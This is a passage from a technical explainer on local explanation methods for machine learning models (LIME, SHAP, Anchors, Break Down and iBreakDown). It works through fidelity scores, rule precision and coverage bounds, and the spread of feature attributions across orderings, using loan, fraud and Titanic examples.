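The software will still return one answer. Ridge regression returns slopes of about 1 each, because its penalty depends on the sum of their squares, which is 2 for the middle row and 4 for the others. Those slopes happen to be right for this model, but a model that gave two points for the loan and none for the repayment would produce the same outputs on these perturbations and so get the same explanation. A feature-selection step that kept only one of the two features would assign both points to that feature, also with a perfect score.

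To tell the models apart, the explainer would need to change the repayment while keeping the loan. The model with one point for each would then output 1, and a surrogate with slopes of 2 and 0 would output 2. The R² on the original perturbations does not measure this difference.

### LIME and SHAP in the LEAF study

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021) introduced a set of tests called LEAF and applied them to LIME and KernelSHAP. LEAF measures local fidelity with an F1 score rather than an R², comparing the surrogate's yes-or-no classifications with the model's near the case being explained. The F1 score combines the share of the surrogate's "yes" classifications that match the model's with the share of the model's "yes" classifications that the surrogate reproduces.

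LEAF also has three other scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- Local concordance is 1 minus the gap between the two outputs for the case itself, counting only the features shown to the user.
- Reiteration similarity is the average overlap between the features chosen in repeated runs.
- Prescriptivity tests the explanation as advice. It uses the surrogate to find the smallest change that should bring the output to 0.5, then checks how close the model's output gets.

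The study used four datasets, on drug consumption, heart risk, breast cancer and irregular heartbeat, each with 10 to 279 features. It trained six kinds of classifier, from a linear model to a small neural network. The main comparisons used explanations of 100 cases per setting, each repeated 50 times.

In one case from the drug data, a random forest gave a probability of 0.72 that a person often consumed caffeine. With four features shown, the results were:

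| Score | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |

SHAP also had the higher prescriptivity and chose the same four features every time. Its concordance was below 1 because the study kept only the top four of ten attributions, which brought the total to 0.67 instead of 0.72.

A fidelity gap like this comes partly from how the methods are compared. LIME fits its surrogate to nearby perturbations, while SHAP divides up the difference in prediction between the case and the background data. To score SHAP, the researchers had to turn its attributions into a linear model by dividing each by the feature's distance from its background value. They warn that the fidelity score may favour methods like LIME.

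The loan case has the same pattern with much smaller gaps. The SHAP attributions match the model exactly for the applicant and LIME's surrogate doesn't, but LIME has the higher R² on the eight weighted combinations, 0.964 compared with 0.918 for SHAP.

Fidelity also depended on the classifier. On the drug data, only LIME's explanations of the linear, logistic and random-forest models had high fidelity. Both methods scored very poorly on the neural network and the support vector machine, which separates classes with a curved boundary. SHAP lost its perfect repeatability on the larger datasets, where it had to sample combinations of features. The study concluded that SHAP was not generally more stable than LIME.

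These results describe the software of 2021, when, for example, KernelSHAP did not yet have a default limit of ten features. The figures of 0.762 and 0.375 come from a single case, so they show that the scores can diverge but not how far they usually do.

### A test on the explainer's own perturbations

Slack and colleagues object that fidelity depends heavily on how the explainer generates its perturbations, and so doesn't accurately measure an explanation's quality. In the two-feature risk model, for example, an explainer that never varies the loan and the repayment separately can't test whether it has divided the points correctly between them. The LEAF study adds that perturbations may be unlike any real case, and models can behave erratically on such inputs. A surrogate's score could then depend on how well it matches behaviour that no applicant will ever encounter.

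*Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (2022), by Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, shows that explanations can score high on fidelity and low on another test. They explained three models on each of three datasets, including one on German credit applicants, and averaged the scores over 50 cases. LIME's fidelity, measured as the share of its own training perturbations on which surrogate and model agreed, was always between 0.95 and 0.99. They also removed features in order of importance and measured how well importance correlated with the effect on the model. A perfect correlation is 1, and LIME averaged only 0.03 to 0.34. SHAP had lower fidelity but averaged 0.19 to 0.57 on this test.

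The second test is imperfect too, because removing features also creates unusual inputs and the results varied a great deal between cases. A surrogate can also have high agreement with the model without distinguishing between inputs. If the model predicts "default" for 95 per cent of the perturbations, a surrogate that always predicts "default" agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, but its R² is 0.

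A low fidelity score can still reveal a bad surrogate, which is the argument for reporting it. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a linear surrogate may not suit a model that is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested estimating the fit on the perturbations, showing it to the user and using it to choose between types of surrogate. This would work in the fraud example, where a user who saw an R² of 0 would know to ignore the two zero attributions.

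ELI5 treats the score in the same one-sided way. Its documentation says not to trust an explanation with a low score, but warns that a high score may only mean that the perturbations were too easy or the neighbourhood too small to be interesting. This rule is sensible because the explainer's own perturbations are the easiest test available for a surrogate. Passing that test doesn't show how well the surrogate would do on other inputs, such as real applicants with similar data.

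Even a low R² can occur when the surrogate's errors are small, because R² is relative to how much the model's output varies. Suppose the fraud model gave 0.701 when the two answers disagreed and 0.699 when they agreed. The best linear surrogate would output 0.700 every time, and R² would still be 0, but the surrogate would never be wrong by more than 0.001. The typical error distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.001 here and 0.5 in the original fraud model. LIME could calculate it from the outputs and weights it already uses for R².

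## What do a rule's precision and coverage tell the user?

An Anchors rule specifies which other cases it applies to, while a LIME explanation doesn't, even with a high fit score. But the rule's precision and coverage are estimates that depend on how the program generates perturbations.

### The definition of an anchor

In the earlier film-review example, LIME gave the word "not" a positive score without showing that the effect depends on the word "bad". For the same prediction, Ribeiro and colleagues give an anchor, a rule that applies only when the review contains both "not" and "bad".

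Formally, a rule $A$ is an anchor for the case $x$ if

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr]\ge\tau,\qquad A(x)=1$$

$D$ is the distribution from which the program draws perturbations, and $D(z\mid A)$ is the same distribution limited to perturbations that satisfy the rule. $A(x)=1$ means that the case satisfies the rule. Here $f$ is the predicted class rather than the probability, so the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when a perturbation gets the same class as the case and 0 otherwise. A perturbation that lowered the refused applicant's default probability from 0.70 to 0.51 would still count as a match, because the bank refuses anyone above 0.50.

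The program can only estimate the precision from samples, so Ribeiro and colleagues require it to reach the threshold $\tau$ with high probability. Among the rules that do, the method looks for the one with the widest coverage:

$$\max_{A}\ \mathrm{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z)}[A(z)]$$

Coverage is the probability that a random perturbation satisfies the rule. Setting the threshold $\tau=0.95$ allows the prediction to change in up to 5 per cent of the perturbations that satisfy the rule. Setting $\delta=0.05$ allows a 5 per cent chance that an unlucky sample makes a rule look precise enough when it isn't. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the precision but doesn't remove the exceptions to the rule.

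Rules can describe interactions that a linear surrogate cannot represent. In the earlier fraud example, where LIME gave both features a score of zero, the rule "claims a job and the records show none" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25.

### How the search builds a rule

The simplest version of the search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. For the refused loan applicant, the candidates might have these values:

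| Rule | True precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Credit score at most 649 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Loan at least 15,000 dollars | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| At most one year in the job | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score at most 649 and at most one year in the job | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Score at most 649 and loan at least 15,000 dollars | 0.96 | 0.08 |

The search picks the credit score condition first because it has the highest precision of any single condition. It then tries adding each of the other conditions and stops at the rule that combines the credit score and loan conditions, which passes the 0.95 threshold.

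The program doesn't know the candidate rules' true precisions, and every sample requires a call to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice between candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate rule is an arm, and the program pulls it by drawing a perturbation that satisfies the rule and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

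The program chooses between the arms with an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision:

1. It finds the candidate with the highest estimated precision.
2. Among the others, it finds the one with the highest upper bound.
3. It draws more samples for both and updates their bounds.
4. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the leader's lower bound.

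In the loan case, the search soon rules out the job condition, so it uses most of its samples to compare the score condition with the loan condition. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen condition's precision is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, so the search may choose a condition up to 10 percentage points less precise than the best one available.

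The program then checks whether the winning rule is precise enough to be an anchor. If $\tau$ lies between the lower and upper bounds on the rule's precision, the program keeps sampling until one of the bounds crosses $\tau$. If the rule isn't precise enough, the search adds another condition.

This version of the search can't undo a bad choice. Suppose the fraud model's input also included twenty irrelevant features. Each condition on its own would have a precision of 0.5, so the search might start with an irrelevant one and keep it in the final rule, which would reduce coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the ten most precise candidates at each length and returns the rule with the highest coverage that meets the precision threshold. Adding a condition never increases coverage, so the search can discard any candidate that covers less than the best anchor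 found so far.

In their experiments, each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) uses the same definitions of precision and coverage but tries to save time by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

### How many samples are enough?

The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ samples keep the prediction, a simplified lower bound is the smallest $q$ for which

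$$n\left[\hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right]\le\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Suppose $\log(1/\delta)=3$, so $\delta$ is about 0.05, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.95. The table also shows the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, $\hat p-\sqrt{3/(2n)}$. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the Anchors paper, looked for the shortest precise rule and used Hoeffding bounds to compare candidates.

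| Samples that keep the prediction | Estimated precision | KL lower bound | Hoeffding lower bound | Decision with the KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 of 100 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | Keep sampling |
| 970 of 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.955 | 0.93 | Accept the rule |

The estimated precision is the same in both rows, but only the larger sample rules out a true precision below 0.95 at this level of confidence. If the estimate stayed at 0.97, the KL bound would reach 0.95 after about 615 samples and the Hoeffding bound after about 3,750. The KL bound needs fewer samples because it takes into account that a share close to 1 varies less from sample to sample than a share close to 0.5.

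The real algorithm uses a larger exploration term than 3 when it compares candidates. It checks many candidates many times, and with enough checks one of them is likely to look good by luck. In Seldon's source code for Alibi, the term is

$$\beta=\log\frac{405.5\,K\,t^{1.1}}{\delta}+\log\log\frac{405.5\,K\,t^{1.1}}{\delta}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. With ten candidates, ten rounds and a $\delta$ of 0.05, $\beta$ is about 16.5. The lower bound from 970 matches in 1,000 would then be only 0.93.

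Alibi's final check is much more lenient. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, the reference page for tables, gives a default $\delta$ of 0.1 and describes the goal as a precision of at least 0.95 with confidence $1-\delta$. But the code accepts a rule if its estimated precision is at least 0.95 and its lower bound is above 0.90. With the default settings, it keeps only one candidate at each length, and the exploration term in this check is $\log(1/\delta)$, or 2.3. The rule with 97 matches in 100, which failed the stricter test, now has a lower bound of 0.92 and passes. A user of Alibi can have about 90 per cent confidence that the precision is above 0.90, and slightly less if the program checked the rule several times before accepting it.

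When no rule passes, the code returns the failed rule with the highest estimated precision, although according to the documentation it returns the one with the highest coverage.

### Precision on perturbations and precision on real cases

The guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples come from, however many the program draws. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep some patches and superimpose another picture on the rest, which they describe as "quite unrealistic". Their anchor for a photo of a beagle consisted of parts of the dog, and the model still predicted "beagle" with over 90 per cent probability when the rest of the picture was an underwater scene. This reveals something odd about the model, but it isn't an estimate of how well the model would do on ordinary photos.

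Perturbations built from real applicants' data are more realistic, but they can go out of date. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who meets the score-and-loan rule except people with more than ten years in their job. If these people make up 4 per cent of the perturbations that satisfy the rule, its precision is 0.96. If the bank later attracts older applicants and their share of those who meet the rule rises to 20 per cent, the same rule will match the same model's decisions only 80 per cent of the time. Drawing more perturbations from the old data would still give a precision of about 0.96.

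Precision is also an average, so the exceptions may all come from one group. In this example, the rule gives the wrong prediction for everyone with more than ten years in their job. A loan officer who relied on the 0.96 precision for one of these applicants would be badly misled.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their rules on real rows that they had not used to build the rules. They trained three types of model on each of three datasets (income, reoffending and loans) and simulated users who applied each rule to a test set. Average precision ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 per cent and fell below 95 per cent in two of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Simulated users who applied LIME's linear explanations to every case were right only 66 to 81 per cent of the time.

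This is good evidence that precision carries over to new rows from the same dataset, but the test didn't include data from a later period or another population. The comparison with LIME is also less one-sided than it looks, because a sensible user wouldn't apply a local explanation everywhere. When the researchers let the simulated users skip cases where LIME's prediction was uncertain, and tuned the cut-off so that both methods had the same precision, LIME covered more cases in five settings and Anchors in four. Real users couldn't tune the cut-off this way, because that requires the answers for the test set.

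Formal verification is a much stricter test. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used a logical solver to search for inputs that satisfied an explanation but for which the boosted-tree model made a different prediction. Explanations with such counterexamples counted as "optimistic".

| Dataset | Optimistic Anchors rules | Optimistic LIME explanations |
|---|---|---|
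| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% |

The rules behind these figures may still have been right most of the time, because one counterexample anywhere in the feature space is enough to fail the test, even if no real person has that combination of features. A rule with a precision of 0.99 has some exceptions by definition. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the strict test by citing the definition of an anchor as a rule that makes changes to the other features "not matter". If that were literally true, a solver should be able to confirm it. This is a fair objection to that wording, but the formal definition requires only a precision of at least $\tau$.

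A fairer test is whether the rules reach their stated precision. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors with its default threshold of 0.95 on decision trees, where precision is easier to calculate. It concluded that Anchors failed to give precise and short explanations, whether the perturbations were based on the training data or drawn uniformly. The rules often included features that the tree had not used on the path to its prediction. This is stronger evidence against the method than the counterexamples, although it concerns only one type of model.

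Even a perfectly precise rule gives only a sufficient condition for the model's prediction. If the applicant's score rose to 650, she would no longer meet the score-and-loan rule, but the model might still refuse her.

### Rules that cover almost nobody, or everybody

In the same simulations, average coverage ranged from 28.6 per cent for a logistic model of loans to 1.1 per cent for a neural network that predicted reoffending. A rule with 1.1 per cent coverage can describe the model accurately and still be of little use for predicting other cases. Several rules together can cover more cases. For a boosted-tree model of reoffending, one rule covered 4.8 per cent of cases on average, but ten rules chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half.

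Rules tend to be long and cover few cases when the model's prediction is near the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose predicted probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars is 0.57. Almost any change to his data would reverse the prediction, so the anchor has nine conditions, including his age, race, education and occupation. The user learns little from it except that the case is close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful here, as long as the reader doesn't apply it to other people.

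Imbalanced data can also produce a long rule. According to Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions*, perturbations drawn from an imbalanced training set mostly resemble the majority class, so the rule for a minority-class case may need many conditions to preserve the prediction. If a bank refuses only 3 per cent of applicants, for example, most of the values the program fills in for a refused applicant come from people the bank approved.

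For the other 97 per cent, the same bank may get an empty rule. The prediction "approve" already holds for 97 per cent of random perturbations, so a rule with no conditions passes the threshold and has a coverage of 1. Despite its high precision and full coverage, this rule doesn't explain why the model approved a particular person. Precision is therefore informative only when compared with how common the prediction is overall. In the table of candidate rules, the score-and-loan rule raises precision from 0.30 to 0.96.

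Two precise rules can also contradict each other. If one predicts refusal and the other approval, anyone who meets both must be an exception to at least one of them. If both rules have a precision of at least 0.95 under the same distribution, the overlap is at most 5 per cent of the cases under one rule plus 5 per cent of the cases under the other. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore consider such conflicts unlikely, and suggest warning the user and raising the precision threshold if one occurs. But a rule that covers 1 per cent of applicants can still lie entirely inside an opposing rule that covers 20 per cent, in which case everyone under the narrower rule would get two contradictory explanations.

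Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, propose adding conditions to rules that conflict with their neighbours. On six benchmark datasets, this reduced their measure of contradiction by 10.6 per cent on average and hardly changed how well the rules predicted the true labels. They used LUX, an explainer that builds its rules from small decision trees, so the results don't show how often Anchors has this problem.

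### What theory shows about Anchors on text

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) published the first theoretical analysis of Anchors for text in *A Sea of Words*. They studied an idealised version of the method that checks every possible rule, applied to models that represent a text by its word counts and give rare words more weight. In their experiments, this version and the standard software gave very similar results.

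The 2018 paper describes perturbing text by replacing words with similar ones, but the default software replaces each word outside the rule, with a probability of one half, with a meaningless placeholder. In one example, a restaurant review gets the rule "great, not, bad, fine" with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The precision comes from copies of this one review with some words blanked out. The coverage is the share of all reviews in the dataset that contain the four words. The user can't infer that the model labels 97 per cent of the other reviews containing these words positive, because the program never tested them.

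The formal definition requires measuring coverage on the perturbations, which would give a different number. Each perturbation keeps each word with probability one half, so any four-word rule has a coverage of $(1/2)^4=0.0625$, whether its words are common or rare.

The default software looks for the shortest precise rule and doesn't calculate coverage during the search. In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) explain that calculating coverage can take a lot of computation and that the user may not have a collection of texts to measure it on. Shorter rules usually cover more texts, but a rule with one rare word can cover fewer than a rule with two common words.

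This way of sampling can leave an essential word out of the explanation. Suppose a model labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and "good" appears once. If the rule fixes only "good", the prediction changes when the program blanks out every "very". If "very" appears $m$ times, this happens with probability $2^{-m}$.

| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of the rule "good" | Rule returned at a threshold of 0.95 |
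|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | "very" and "good" |
| 4 | 0.9375 | "very" and "good" |
| 5 | 0.969 | "good" |

Lopardo and colleagues confirmed the change between four and five occurrences by running the actual software 100 times on each version. The model's positive label depends equally on "very" in both versions, but a reader who sees the rule "good" would expect a positive label for any review with that word, and would be wrong whenever "very" is missing. The reader can't detect this problem from the stated precision, because it correctly describes the perturbations.

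Other results are more reassuring. The idealised version never includes a word that the model ignores, although the real software sometimes does because of sampling error. For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues show that the precision is approximately

$$\mathrm{Prec}(A)\approx 1-\Phi\bigl(L(A)\bigr),\qquad L(A)=\frac{-\lambda_0-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j v_j(m_j+a_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14\sum_j\lambda_j^2v_j^2(m_j-a_j)}}$$

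$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lambda_0$ is the model's intercept. For word $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the model's coefficient, $v_j$ is the extra weight for rarity, and $m_j$ and $a_j$ are the number of times the word appears in the text and in the rule. $L(A)$ is minus the average score of the perturbations, divided by the standard deviation of those scores, so precision is high when the average is well above zero. Fixing a word with a large positive $\lambda_jv_j$ raises the average most, and the idealised method adds such words first.

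The proven limit on this approximation's error is loose. It is at least 7.15 divided by the square root of the number of distinct words, so for a review with 100 distinct words, the precision could in theory be off by more than 0.7. Lopardo and colleagues report from experiments that the approximation fits well even for short texts, but this isn't guaranteed.

They also compared the software's rules with the words that the theory predicts for logistic models on three sets of reviews. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either list. It averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for the film site IMDB. For reviews that the model gave a probability below 0.75, the overlap rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. Tests on neural networks, with gradients in place of the coefficients, showed broadly the same pattern.

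When the model is confident, many different short rules pass the precision threshold, and the software returns one of them more or less at random. High precision therefore doesn't mean that the words in the rule affect the model's prediction more than the words left out.

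## What does variation across feature orderings show?

An anchor can include two conditions that matter only in combination, such as a low credit score and a large loan. An attribution method has to divide their joint effect between the two features, and Break Down's division depends on the order in which it adds them. The spread across orderings measures how much this division changes. It is a useful sign of interactions, but readers can easily mistake it for sampling error.

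### How Break Down builds an explanation

Break Down uses a table of background data, with one past applicant in each row. To add the credit score, the program overwrites that column with the applicant's score of 640, runs the model on every row and records how much the average output changes. It repeats this for the loan column and then for the time in the job, keeping the earlier changes. Every row is then a copy of the applicant's data, so the average output is the applicant's prediction. In this order, the contributions are the +0.20, +0.25 and +0.05 given earlier.

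One version of Staniak and Biecek's greedy search for an order starts from the prediction and works backwards, at each step releasing the feature that keeps the output closest to the original prediction. With twenty features, that takes 210 comparisons. *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions* (Biecek, Gosiewska and colleagues, 2023), the manual for the iBreakDown package, describes a method that needs less computation. It ranks the features once, by how much each changes the average prediction when added first, and then adds them in that order. Twenty features need about 40 averages.

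For the refused applicant, this ranking puts the credit score first (0.20), then the loan (0.10) and the job (0.05). But the loan has the longest bar on the chart, because the feature that comes later gets the whole interaction.

### Two explanations of one survivor

The effect of the order can be much larger. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *iBreakDown*, an earlier version of *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, explain the Titanic prediction for the two-year-old boy in second class. The random forest gave him a 0.964 probability of survival. Two orderings divide his advantage over the average passenger like this:

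| Order | Sex | Age | Second class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −0.19 | +0.81 | −0.066 | +0.554 |
| Sex, age, class | −0.19 | +0.27 | +0.48 | +0.560 |

The totals differ only because of rounding. The paper prints −0.66 for class in the first row, but the contributions add up only if the figure is −0.066.

Travelling second class therefore counts slightly against the boy in one explanation and strongly for him in the other. Swapping age and class in the ordering moves about 0.54 from one feature to the other. This amount is the interaction between them, and it goes to whichever comes later.

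The passenger records contain the same interaction. *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, a chapter of an online textbook, counts the male survivors:

| | Boys aged 16 or under | Men | All males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 13 of 166 (7.8%) | 24 of 178 (13.5%) |
| Everyone else | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 306 of 1,469 (20.8%) | 328 of 1,538 (21.3%) |
| All | 33 of 81 (40.7%) | 319 of 1,635 (19.5%) | 352 of 1,716 (20.5%) |

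Few men in second class survived, but most boys did. If we consider class first, the survival rate falls by 7 percentage points, because most second-class males were men, and considering age next raises it by 78.2 points. In the opposite order, age raises it by 20.2 points and class by 51. If the separate effects of class and age added up, 33.7 per cent of the boys in second class would have survived. The actual rate was 58 points higher.

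Both orderings are valid. The first compares the boy with other males in second class, and the second compares him with other boys. The 91.7 per cent figure is also uncertain for a separate reason: it is based on data from only twelve boys, and trying more orderings would not reveal that uncertainty.

### Turning the orderings into a spread

Gosiewska and Biecek's procedure keeps the model and the case fixed and changes only the order of the features. It draws random orderings, 100 in their example, and computes a full Break Down explanation for each. The mean of a feature's contributions estimates its SHAP value. Gosiewska and Biecek treat the variation in those contributions as the uncertainty of the explanation. On their chart, a thin line runs from the smallest contribution to the largest, and a thick line marks the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the contributions.

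With enough random orderings, the credit score's thick line in the loan case runs from 0.20 to 0.35, and the loan's runs from 0.10 to 0.25. The job contributes 0.05 in every ordering, so its line has no length.

In a model without interactions, every feature's line has zero width, because the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. Overwriting a feature changes only its own term, so the average output changes by the same amount whatever Break Down has already overwritten. A wide line therefore means that the feature interacts with others.

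Gosiewska and Biecek also draw a similar-looking chart from 100 retrained models, with the feature order held fixed. Its lines show how much the explanation depends on the training data, so readers need the caption to tell the two charts apart.

### Ordering spread and standard error

The simplest example of an interaction is a model that outputs 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. In any ordering, the feature added first contributes 0 and the one added second contributes 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orderings, so its exact SHAP value is 0.5.

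Now suppose a program estimates that value from $m$ random orderings. If $C_i(R)$ is the contribution of feature $i$ in ordering $R$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the contributions over all orderings, then the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}C_i(R_r),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt m}$$

Contributions of 0 and 1 in equal numbers have a standard deviation of 0.5.

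| Orderings drawn | Ordering spread $\sigma_i$ | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The spread in an actual sample will be a little above or below 0.5, but it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The standard error does shrink, because it measures how far the estimated average may be from the true average.

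Gosiewska and Biecek write that their chart of retrained models also shows the uncertainty of SHAP, since SHAP is an average over Break Down orderings. But that chart uses a single ordering, so its lines don't describe the average. The thick line in the chart of random orderings shows how much a feature's contribution varies between orderings, not how far off their average might be. In the two-feature model, a program can run both possible orderings and get a SHAP value of exactly 0.5 with no sampling error, but the thick line would still run from 0 to 1.

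The difference is large in practice too. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, another chapter of the textbook, explains a prediction for Henry, a 47-year-old in first class, using 25 random orderings. His class contributes between 0.121 and 0.232, with a mean of 0.159. The standard error of that mean is at most about 0.011, because a standard deviation can't exceed half the range. A reader who took the range for an error bar would instead think the SHAP value could be almost anywhere in it.

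The two quantities are still related, since a feature whose contributions vary more needs more orderings to reach the same standard error. A standard error of 0.01 requires 2,500 orderings for the two-feature model, but fewer than 60 for the credit score, whose contributions have a standard deviation of 0.075. Confidence intervals for SHAP values use the same relationship.

### When a narrow line is misleading

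The interquartile range can miss an interaction completely. Suppose a model outputs 1 if five features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature then contributes 1 when it comes last, which happens in a fifth of the orderings, and 0 in the rest. The middle half of its contributions are all 0, so the thick line has no width, even though the model is purely an interaction. The SHAP value of 0.2 lies outside the line. Both the thin line, which would run from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of 0.4 would show the interaction.

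A small sample of orderings can miss the interaction, so that no measure shows it. According to the manual by Biecek and colleagues, the function for ordering spread draws ten orderings by default, and the package's SHAP function draws 25. With ten orderings, a given feature in the five-feature model has about an 11 per cent chance of never coming last, in which case the program would report a contribution of 0 with no spread. With 25 orderings, the chance is about 0.4 per cent.

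The spread also depends on the background data. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, examine a model for a moving company that recommends hiring only men who are good at lifting. In their data, 50 per cent of applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, and 10 per cent are women who don't. The applicant is a man who lifts well, so the model outputs 1. This is the two-feature model again, but the contributions depend on the comparison group:

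| Comparison group | Being male: added first, added second | Lifting well: added first, added second |
|---|---|---|
| One woman who lifts badly | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| All four combinations, equally common | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50 |
| The company's applicants | 0, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50 |

The averages in the last two rows match the attributions that Merrick and Taly report for two existing methods. The gap between the orderings falls from 1 to 0.10, although the model and the applicant are the same throughout. Most of the company's applicants are men, so the program rarely runs the model on a woman's application. A narrow spread may therefore mean only that the background data contains few cases where the interaction matters.

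The opposite error, a spread with no interaction in the model, can occur when an explainer fills in absent features from similar cases instead of from the whole background. Merrick and Taly also test a model that hires every man and ignores lifting. In their data everyone who lifts well is a man, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.90 to 1. Lifting therefore contributes 0.10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after sex, because the two features are correlated in the data. Break Down avoids this problem because it overwrites one feature at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

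### Why show the spread at all?

Different models can have the same SHAP values. The model that requires both features outputs 1 when both are present, and so does a model that adds 0.5 for each feature present. Each feature's SHAP value is 0.5 in both models. But removing one feature lowers the first model's output to 0 and the second's only to 0.5. The ordering spread distinguishes the models because it is 0.5 for the first and zero for the second, whereas a more precise estimate of the SHAP values would not distinguish them.

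The ends of the range can also help with practical questions. The refused applicant's credit score has a SHAP value of 0.275, but raising the score to the average and changing nothing else would lower the default probability by 0.35. That 0.35 is the score's contribution when it comes last in the ordering. When it comes first, its contribution is 0.20, which is how much a low score adds to the default probability of a typical borrower.

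An average reported without its spread can make large contributions look trivial. The textbook's other example is Johnny, an eight-year-old in first class with a fare of 72. His SHAP values are only 0.025 for class and 0.014 for fare, which suggests that the model hardly uses either. But when each comes first in the ordering, class contributes 0.185 and fare 0.143. Both contributions change sign in other orderings, so they largely cancel out in the average. His age counts in his favour in all 25 orderings.

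The chapter advises caution in reading the SHAP values for fare and class, but also suggests that most applications can show only the averages and leave out the spread. Omitting the spread would hide the reason for the caution. It is better to keep it and label it "range across orderings" instead of "uncertainty", so that readers don't expect it to shrink with more computation.

### How iBreakDown shows an interaction

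Gosiewska and Biecek's own answer to a wide spread is to give the interaction a bar of its own. Their method, iBreakDown, begins by measuring $\Delta_i$, the contribution of each feature when it comes first. It then adds each pair of features together and calculates how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta^{I}_{ij}=v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\varnothing)$$

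As in the SHAP formula, $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in the set $S$ have the applicant's values. The method ranks single features and pairs in one list, by the size of $\Delta_i$ or $\Delta^I_{ij}$, and works down it. If the method reaches a pair before either of its features, the pair gets one combined bar. If one of the features already has a bar, the method skips the pair.

For the two-feature model, each feature's individual effect is 0 and their interaction is 1, so the chart has one bar of +1 for both features together. This removes the arbitrary choice of order.

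In Johnny's explanation, which comes from a larger model, class and fare together raise the average output by only 0.098, much less than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is −0.231. The textbook attributes this to the fare of 72, which was high overall but below the median in first class, so the combination indicates a cheap first-class ticket. The pair ranks second, after age at 0.270, and is shown as a single bar.

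That bar shows +0.039, not +0.098, because the method adds it after age, which interacts with both features. The interaction between age and fare is −0.164, but never appears because age already has its own bar. So iBreakDown reduces the explanation's dependence on the order but doesn't remove it. Checking every pair also takes more computing, and the chapter warns that the method can pick out false interactions in small samples because it doesn't test for statistical significance.

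iBreakDown would not show the interaction for the refused loan. The credit score's effect of 0.20 ranks above the interaction of 0.15, so the score gets its own bar and the method skips the pair. This produces the ordinary Break Down chart, with the interaction included in the loan's +0.25. The package has a setting that multiplies the interactions before ranking them, and doubling them would produce a combined bar of +0.45 for score and loan. Whether an explanation shows an interaction therefore depends partly on a setting that has no obvious right value.

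### How often do interactions occur?

To find out how common interactions are, Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 public datasets for yes-or-no classification, each with fewer than 100 features and no missing values. They trained four models on each dataset: a random forest and three boosted-tree models with trees of depth 1, 2 and 3. Depth 1 allows no interactions, depth 2 allows interactions between two features, and depth 3 among three. They explained 50 cases per model, or 5,600 in all.

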